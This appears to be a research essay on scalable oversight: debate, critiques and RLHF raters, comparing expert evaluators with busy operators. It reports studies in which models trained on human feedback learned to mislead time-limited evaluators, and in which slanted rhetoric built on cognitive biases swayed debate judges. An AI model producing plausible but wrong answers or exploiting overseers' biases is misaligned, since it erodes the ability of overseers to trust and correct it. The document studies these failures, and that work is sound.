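# Expert evaluators and busy operators: whose competence scalable oversight should assume

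## What scalable oversight is and what it asks of a person

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge AI work that, without help, they could not check well or would need too much time or money to check. The term dates back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field. An overseer is any person whose judgement helps to train, approve, correct or stop an AI system. This includes the contractor who compares chatbot answers for an hourly wage and the doctor who reads a scan after software has marked it.

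Developers need human judgement during training because most useful tasks have no automatic score. A program can work out who won a game of Go, but for most tasks people have to supply the training signal by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, human raters compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that if the raters do not check carefully, the model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain exactly the sort of flaws people overlook.

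Limited time was part of the problem of scalable oversight from the start. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, training would reward the robot for satisfying a user who spends a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the developer relies on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass that test by hiding the mess under the rug. The developer then has to work out how to use what the paper calls a "limited oversight budget".

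The need continues after release. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, can combine actions in ways that no test could list beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone therefore has to assess the actions while the system runs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define this job as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening where necessary. They measure success by how much rarer and less severe harm becomes.

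### Three ways to stretch a judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed person decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which both systems state an answer and then take turns making short statements, each trying only to win. In its example about choosing a holiday, one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the first system mentions that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time; the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge considers only the line of argument on which the systems clash, not everything relevant to the two places. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test experimentally. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy,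 in which a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to convince the judge.

A simpler form of help is a written list of faults. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries, reasoning that a person can confirm a fault more easily than find one. Paid labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI trained their model, CriticGPT, largely on answers into which contractors had inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers, though it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with it caught about as many as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

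Splitting a task into parts lets a person judge one small piece at a time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise the summaries until it had covered the whole book, while labellers judged single steps. Reading a full book took a labeller over 12 hours and writing a summary another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the split tasks. Splitting saved time, but the finished summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. In iterated amplification, a more general scheme from Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a question into subquestions, hands them to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns from the combined result. In their experiments a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, so the results do not show whether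 people can divide up real work this way.

There is little evidence from ordinary use for any of these. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI company running such oversight protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents and calls it premature to rank debate against methods that check intermediate steps, because open-ended agent work often lacks steps with a verifiable answer.

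### Too hard to understand, or too much to read

The term "scalable oversight" covers two different problems. The first is work that the overseer could not understand with any amount of time. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than people do. A person shown one of its moves cannot judge it without being roughly as strong a player. The second is work that the overseer could check one item at a time, but that arrives too fast for them to check all of it.

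Definitions of scalable oversight tend to focus on the problem of understanding. The definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) refers to systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand" and does not mention volume. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the problem of understanding, because "scalable oversight" can also mean covering a large number of inputs.

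The remedies differ too. A reviewer may miss a failure because they lack the understanding needed to find it, or because people are fallible. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), further review helps only with fallibility. A second reader or a longer shift will catch slips, but won't do much for a team in which nobody can follow the work.

Experiments can blur the line between lacking knowledge and lacking time. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable AI assistant and two sets of questions. One set came from specialised exams in which the participants lacked knowledge. The other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could have understood the stories, but the researchers gave them only five minutes so that they would depend on the assistant. In both tasks, people with the assistant beat the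 assistant alone by about 10 percentage points. The story result concerns shortage of time, though the paper presents it as evidence about overseeing systems that exceed human ability.

AI output can become too plentiful for people to review or go beyond experts' understanding, and which happens first depends on the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. That is plausible for software. In Go, however, AI played moves that experts couldn't understand while there were still few enough to examine.

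Theorists have begun to count the judge's effort as well. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the "debate query complexity" of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. Its main technique is cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step that is supposedly wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation built from *m* elementary logic operations, the judge needs at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits: log₂ *m* to read which step the opponent has picked, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. For a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge must therefore read at most 23 bits. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never misreads a step. Nobody has yet worked out how long a tired person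 would take to check those bits.

### The expert evaluator and the busy operator

How much any of these methods helps depends on who is judging. An expert evaluator is an overseer whose main task is judging, and whom an organisation has selected and trained for it and given enough time for each item. A busy operator reviews AI output as part of a job, under a quota, a queue or competing duties. The operator may have had little training for this, has seconds or minutes for each item, and gives it whatever attention the rest of the job leaves.

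"Expert evaluator" and "busy operator" describe circumstances, and one person can be both. A radiologist with forty scans waiting at the end of a night shift is a busy operator. The next morning, when a research team pays her to grade ten scans without interruption, she is an expert evaluator with the same knowledge. The same thing happens inside AI companies, where the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar split in anyone who uses an AI agent, because the user wants to get a task done and must also supervise the agent doing it.

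Bowman and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone who knows the subject. Their "non-expert participants" lacked that knowledge, but they came through a data-labelling company that handled their qualification and training. In preparation and attention, such people are closer to the expert evaluator than to a nurse or a call handler.

Even with plenty of time, an expert evaluator can miss a good deal. The human reviewers in the CriticGPT study had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes for each piece of code, but they still caught fewer planted bugs than the models. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The raters whom Jain and colleagues hired online, without selecting for fact-checking skill, judged single sentences at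 25.2 an hour, or about 2.4 minutes each, and were right 75.1% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but they show that "enough time" has no fixed length.

### Counting what gets through

Four quantities describe a review arrangement:

- The review budget is the human time available for each item to be checked. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, traces the idea of supervision as a costly, budgeted resource to the scalable-oversight literature.
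- The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects or corrects.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags or rejects.
- The base rate is the share of all items in the queue that are wrong.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure attention. *Beyond detection rate* argues against relying on detections alone, because the detection rate depends on both how well people can tell a target from a non-target and how readily they report one.

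In an invented example, a system produces 2,000 outputs a day, of which 20 are wrong, a base rate of 1%. A careful check takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a skim catches 30%.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Outputs read | Time for each | Wrong outputs among them | Errors caught | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read everything | 2,000 | 10 minutes | 20 | 18 | 333 |
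| One operator skims everything | 2,000 | 14.4 seconds | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| One operator reads a random 48 | 48 | 10 minutes | 0.48 on average | 0.43 on average | 8 |
| One operator reads 48 that software picked | 48 | 10 minutes | 12 | 10.8 on average | 8 |

Reading everything carefully would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. One person working alone would catch fewer errors by checking a random sample carefully than by skimming. The 48 careful checks would catch 0.43 errors on average, while the skim would catch six. On about three days in five, the random sample would contain no wrong output. Skimming would catch fewer errors than random careful checks only if it caught less than roughly 2% of them.

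Most of the gain comes from choosing what to read. If software selects 48 outputs that include 12 of the 20 errors, the operator catches 10.8 of them in the same eight hours. Careful reading beats the skim only if the selection includes at least seven errors. Passing an item from an automatic system to a person for a decision is called escalation. Its weakness is that some errors are never escalated. In the same row of the table, eight wrong outputs never reach the operator, so even a skilled operator can't catch them.

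The low base rate also means that most flags can be false alarms, even when reviewers are skilled. Suppose that reviewers read everything with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. They flag 18 of the 20 wrong outputs and 99 of the 1,980 correct ones, so only 15% of the flagged outputs are wrong. If half the outputs were wrong, as in many laboratory tasks, the same reviewers would flag 950, and 900 of those, or 95%, would be wrong.

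### How review fails

The example treats catch rates as fixed, but people's catch rates change over time and depend on how rare errors are and what the machine has already suggested. Psychologists were measuring some of these effects long before anyone reviewed a language model's output.

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. The story questions that Bowman and colleagues used are designed so that any fluent, college-educated adult can answer them after reading the story thoroughly. With five minutes and no assistance, four of the five participants averaged 49%. The fifth scored 89%, and the researchers excluded that person from the results because the study design called for people who needed the model's help. A single figure for hurried reviewers can therefore hide large differences between them.

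Attention declines over a long watch even when the observer isn't rushed. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how he built a laboratory version of the task, in which observers watched a clock hand and reported its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards. Later work, reviewed in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, found that this decline, called the vigilance decrement, can begin within five minutes on demanding tasks. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but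 urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether tired observers see less or only become more reluctant to report what they see.

Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment, whereas a document or scan stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, but people still miss rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that miss rates rise sharply as targets become rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. When untrained observers search for something present in 10% of images or fewer, they can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Targets are far rarer in breast screening, with three or four cancers for every 1,000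 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

One explanation is that searchers who rarely find anything learn to answer "absent" quickly and to accept only the most obvious targets. Another is that their attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses in an experiment with 60 people to this cause. Under either explanation, a reviewer's catch rate on a test set where half the items are wrong is probably higher than it will be when only one item in a hundred is wrong. These experiments used image searches, so they don't show how large the drop is for someone reading text or code.

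In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the more its human operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, offer some support. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who learned without it. Because these developers were learners, the result tells us more about how overseers acquire skill than about how veterans lose it.

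Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it can affect people whose skills are intact. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. But in an experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1996, which Bodkin and colleagues also cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less.

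Alert fatigue is falling responsiveness to warnings among people who receive many of them, especially uninformative ones. Network security analysts work under conditions that cause it. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes them sifting large numbers of automatic alerts, most of them false positives, in monotonous work that demands sustained attention. The low base rate of errors explains part of the temptation to dismiss alerts. If software with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate raised the 117 flags in the invented example, an operator who dismissed every flag unread would be right 85% of the time and would let all 20 errors through.

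## The judge in debate experiments

### What the original proposal requires

Debate is appealing because the judge can be much less capable than the debaters. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory different problems take to solve. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. Alone, the algorithm can answer only questions in the class P. If one system gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can handle questions in NP. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, it can settle any question in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class and includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

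One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The debaters keep halving the range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

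Unlike an algorithm, a human judge makes mistakes and has opinions, and must also follow some unfamiliar rules. In competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, but in Irving and colleagues' game a debater only has to refute one point, because otherwise the argument could not narrow to a single dispute. They worry that a judge who finds one point emotionally convincing will go on believing it after the opponent has shown that another is misleading. The judge should also reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and argues this successfully. On an unfamiliar subject, the judge may have to decide whether one statement follows from three others without knowing what most of the words mean.

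People also suffer from belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do. They say that whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question. They list several remedies in case people fall short: taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, improving the instructions, training people, or identifying the questions people can't judge and leaving them out. They found mixed evidence on whether time pressure affects belief bias. Two earlier psychology papers reported that it does, and another reported that it does not.

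These remedies assume that somebody can choose the judge. That is reasonable for the proposal, because its debates take place during training, and the trained system can then answer without a debate or a judge. Irving and colleagues also expected human time to be too expensive for every training debate, so a model trained to predict human verdicts would decide most of them. A developer could therefore rely on a fairly small number of carefully chosen people. A hospital or call centre that wanted its own staff to judge debates about live decisions would be using the method for something other than training.

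### Crowd workers with 90 seconds

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested judges whose time limits were fairly close to those of busy operators. The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, hired writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the correct answer and for one wrong answer, and picked short quotations as evidence. The judges had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and the arguments, then up to 30 more seconds to choose an answer.

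The researchers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating could apply. Of the 400 who took a reading test, 249 scored above the 90% threshold, and 194 of those went on to judge. They earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, or about $16.40 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time. About one task in ten was an easy attention check, and 6.2% of the workers failed enough of these to lose access to the work.

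The arguments did not make workers more accurate. About half the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' criteria for a tempting answer. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. In a later survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

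Longer time limits made almost no difference either, at least within a narrow range. In pilots with a separate group of workers, Parrish and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy at limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. They concede that 120 seconds may still have been too short. But in the main experiment, the median worker who saw the arguments finished in 57 seconds, well before the time limit. Workers who are paid by the question have a reason to move on quickly even when the limit is longer.

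The same group then tried better judges, more time and a second round of argument in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired 32 of 144 freelance applicants and kept the 16 who were most accurate in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. New writers supplied a counter-argument to each side's case. Judges could also abstain, and a confident wrong answer lost them as much as a confident right one earned.

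The arguments still brought no significant gain in accuracy. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, against 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments. Some judges had admitted in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they did not like to look indecisive. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, the error rates were almost identical, 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them. The follow-up makes it hard to blame the first result on hurry or careless workers alone, because its judges were selected and had more than three times as long, yet benefited no more from the arguments than the crowd workers had.

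### Judges who could take their time

The next experiment differed from the previous one in much more than its judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY stories, but its judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they chose to quote, which came to 3.5% of the story on average. After each round the judge could question the debaters, then either ask for another round or stop and give a verdict.

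All 19 participants were New York University employees who acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The university paid them by the hour, regardless of their scores. They learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong.

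A leaderboard ranked the judges by average score. Each session's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked to continue. The second term discouraged long sessions without limiting their length. A judge who declared the question 50–50 at once would score −1. For a judge who was 90% sure, another round would make up for the penalty if it raised that confidence by about two percentage points.

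Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, with accuracy at 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. Accuracy varied a good deal among judges. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

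Michael and colleagues then read through the roughly 25 human debates that had ended in a wrong verdict and labelled each with one or more causes.

- In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story.
- In 38%, the judge was inattentive and missed a clear argument from the honest side.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a mistaken intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.
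- In 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

With so few debates, 38% is only nine or ten cases. But the judges were practised debaters with hourly pay, a public ranking and no deadline, and they still overlooked clear arguments and quit early. Michael and colleagues suspect that their scoring formula failed to account for the effort of judging another round. They propose requiring at least one more round after the first, and after any change of mind. For future work, they adopt a recommendation from a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell to test and train judges on hard questions that exploit cognitive and social biases, to see whether debate still works on them.

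Khan, Hughes and colleagues put the most work into preparing their judges (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). They recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In a week of training, the recruits answered 24 questions and saw the correct answers. In a second week, they answered 24 harder ones without feedback. The researchers then dropped those whose verdicts agreed least with the group's or whose written explanations were poor, which left 21. They chose not to select on accuracy because a developer overseeing systems that know more than people do would have no answer key. They later found that ranking judges by agreement gave very similar results to ranking them by accuracy.

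The remaining judges spent one to two hours on an exercise in setting their confidence, then five weeks on trial versions of the experiment before the main test. The researchers report more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgements. If those hours cover all the judgements, each took at least nine minutes on average.

In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides over three rounds, in transcripts of at most 900 words. Judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Pooling six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to as much as 98% but took six times the labour. Separately, setting aside verdicts given with less than 75% confidence raised it to 94% but left 35% of the questions undecided.

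### Why the four studies don't isolate the judge

The experiments differ in too many ways besides their judges for these results to show that debate fails with hurried crowd workers and succeeds with trained, patient judges.

| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Debaters | Questions from the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowd workers | 90 seconds | Hired writers | No | No gain over quotations alone |
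| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | Hired writers | No | No gain over quotations alone |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers | Quoted passages only | The same 19 people | Yes | 84%, against 74% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | Quoted passages only | GPT-4-Turbo | In some sessions | 88%, against 78% in consultancy |

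Michael and colleagues offer three explanations, none about the quality of the judges, for why their result differed from the earlier ones. Their debaters always had to expect another challenge, which discouraged false claims. Their judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debate because they had no story to search.

The ability to ask questions is probably the least important of these. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in debates with and without questions from the judge. Access to the story probably matters more. A judge who can search the text and has the relevant passages marked already has most of what the debaters could offer. Without the text, the judge learns everything from the debaters, so even a bare quotation is valuable. Thirteen of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire said they relied mostly on the quotations. The rise from 60%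 to 88% therefore combines the benefit of seeing some evidence with the benefit of hearing two sides argue about it. Comparing debate with consultancy, where judges also saw quotations, is a fairer test of debate itself.

The debaters' skill also changed, and human judges in Khan and colleagues' trials did worse when weaker models argued. The most common cause of error in debate was a poor case from the honest side, which can leave even a good judge without the evidence they need.

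The clearest evidence on judging ability in these papers comes from language models acting as judges. Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three models, and GPT-4-Turbo reached more accurate verdicts than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout. So a better judge got more out of a debate when everything else was held fixed. Finding out how much judging ability matters for people would require giving identical debates to selected and unselected judges with the same time limit, which none of the four studies did.

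All four are also dated, because their debaters were people or models from 2023, which argued far less well than current systems. Khan and colleagues found that as debaters became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. If that trend has continued, debate should now have a larger advantage over consultancy. But the finding depends on a source text that software could check quotations against, and many workplace decisions have no such text.

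### Strong opinions and slanted rhetoric

The story questions were also convenient because hardly any judge cared about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people had firm views. Its judges decided whether 121 factual claims about COVID-19 were true, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. The researchers also removed some completed tasks for poor quality. A task took about 11 minutes on average, so a judge could assess about 43 claims in an eight-hour day.

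Judges gave an answer before and after the exchange, so the experiment shows the effect of the exchange itself. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Much of the difference came from judges who had been right to begin with. In the 140 consultancies where the judge started with the correct answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge still held that answer at the end in only 49.3%. Hearing an opposing voice gave some protection. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

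For judges with sceptical beliefs, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, at 4.7 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. After 11 minutes and three rounds of argument with cited sources, judges in the debates were still wrong about three claims in ten. These judges brought their own beliefs to the task, which made it harder than the story questions in at least one respect, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that they were worse than Khan and colleagues' judges.

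In both sets of experiments the debaters were trying to persuade, but nobody had built their arguments around a known weakness in human judgement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments built that way, using 68 generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a common bias, without changing the facts of the case. The rewritten side was correct in only some of these debates.

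Each of the 369 participants in the analysis judged one debate. On average, slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is the shift in one direction from a middle point, so the estimated difference between a debate slanted towards one suspect and the same debate slanted towards the other is twice as large, about 17 points. The researchers tried four styles, and all four estimated effects were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant alone.

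Two design choices affect how well this result generalizes. Liu and colleagues kept a slanted debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the 8.6 points come from rhetoric already selected for its effectiveness. That may be realistic, because training a debater to win would also favour whatever sways the judge. The researchers also rewrote one side without changing the opponent's turns, so the opponent never replied to the slanted version. This makes the test harsher than a real debate, which is supposed to work because an opponent can point out a trick. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to unanswered rhetoric, but not how much of its effect a prepared opponent could undo.

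### Judges an employer can't exclude

Conditions in Liu and colleagues' experiment were fairly favourable to careful judging. Participants had a perfect approval record on Prolific, earned the equivalent of $18 an hour, received a bonus for naming the real culprit, and practised first. The software showed the debate one turn at a time, held each turn on the screen for a minimum period, and accepted a verdict only after participants had marked every turn as read. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 31 for failing a check on the story or for reading faster than 400 words a minute. The shift of 8.6 points was measured among the remaining 369.

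Most of the other experiments also screened their judges for effort, accuracy or agreement with the group. This is sensible for research, because an experiment can't show whether arguments help if the judges don't read them. A developer who collects verdicts for training can apply the same filters and discard the hasty ones. An employer whose staff check AI output during a shift can retrain people or move them to other work, but their hasty verdicts have already taken effect. The error rate should therefore include those verdicts, as well as the verdicts of staff who would have failed the screening.

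Nobody has measured how much accuracy would fall if the excluded people were put back. If the nine judges dropped from Khan and colleagues' study had gained nothing from a debate and scored 60%, and all 30 judges had judged equally often, average accuracy would have been about 80% instead of 88%. This is a rough lower estimate, since the dropped judges would probably have scored above 60%. But it covers only differences between people, and it assumes that the other 21 judges would still spend at least nine minutes on each verdict.

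Time is the harder constraint to relax. Khan and colleagues' transcripts could be up to 900 words long. To read one of that length in 90 seconds, the limit that Parrish and colleagues set, an operator would have to read 600 words a minute, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read faster than 400. At 400 words a minute, reading alone takes two and a quarter minutes, and the judge still needs time to compare quotations and decide who is right. The accuracy figures of 84% and 88% come from people who had that time, so they can't be used as estimates for an operator who doesn't.

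## The paid rater in training from human feedback

Developers usually collect human judgement more simply than through debate, by paying people to read chatbot answers and say which are better. These raters resemble expert evaluators in that companies select them and judging is their main task. But they also resemble busy operators, because some have had only minutes to check an answer on a subject they never studied. Their mistakes can spread further than those of someone reviewing output at work, since ratings help shape the answers a model later gives to everyone.

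### How a rating becomes a training signal

RLHF has three steps: data collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation (*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Raters first compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a separate AI system, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Finally, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers need the reward model because they could not pay people to read every answer a chatbot writes during training.

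A common type of reward model gives each answer a numerical score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the model assumes that a rater will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

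Anything that regularly sways raters ends up in the reward model's scores. Suppose that when two answers are both wrong, raters choose the more confident one 73% of the time. The reward model can fit this pattern by scoring the more confident answer one point higher. The chatbot can then gain that point by sounding confident about everything, including questions no rater saw.

Random carelessness does less harm than a habit that raters share. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and one rater in ten picks at random. Overall, raters still choose the better answer 77% of the time, and collecting more ratings will average out the noise. But more ratings won't remove a preference for confident answers if nearly every rater has it. Poor instructions can also push many raters in the same direction, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human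 Feedback* warns that unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias.

### Three rewards, and why optimisation widens the gap

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that people tend to run together when they talk about human feedback:

- R* is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several for each item, which costs too much for large-scale training.
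- R^human is the verdict of individual people with limited time. They take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
- R^train is the automatic stand-in that the chatbot is optimised against, usually a reward model trained on R^human.

R* corresponds roughly to the expert evaluator, and R^human to someone working under an operator's time limit. Before any optimisation, the difference between them is just an error rate. An invented example shows how optimisation changes which errors the rater sees.

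| Kind of answer (invented figures) | Chance that the rater approves it | Share of answers before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong but plausible | 80% | 10% | 50% |

The rater judges each kind of answer exactly as before, and half the answers are still correct. But overall approval has risen from 57% to 85%, and the catch rate has fallen from 76% to 20%. A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved a great deal.

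Training doesn't have to turn out this way. If the model had replaced its obvious errors with correct answers instead, approval would have reached 89%, because this rater likes correct answers best. What the model learns therefore depends partly on whether it can produce correct answers, and this matters for the experiment that Wen and colleagues ran.

### What happened to the evaluators

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model answered questions about the long QuALITY stories used in the debate experiments, reduced to two options each, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 automatic tests each. The models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, had about 7 billion parameters and are far less capable than current systems.

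There were three versions of R^train. For the story questions, one reward model was trained on judgements that Khan and colleagues' annotators had made without a time limit, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

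The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a training phase. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who just agreed with the model. For programming, they hired 20 students and kept 10, removing some for cheating or carelessness. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the story on the screen, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They saw 250 questions from each task.

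| What the model was trained to satisfy | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from judgements of story answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
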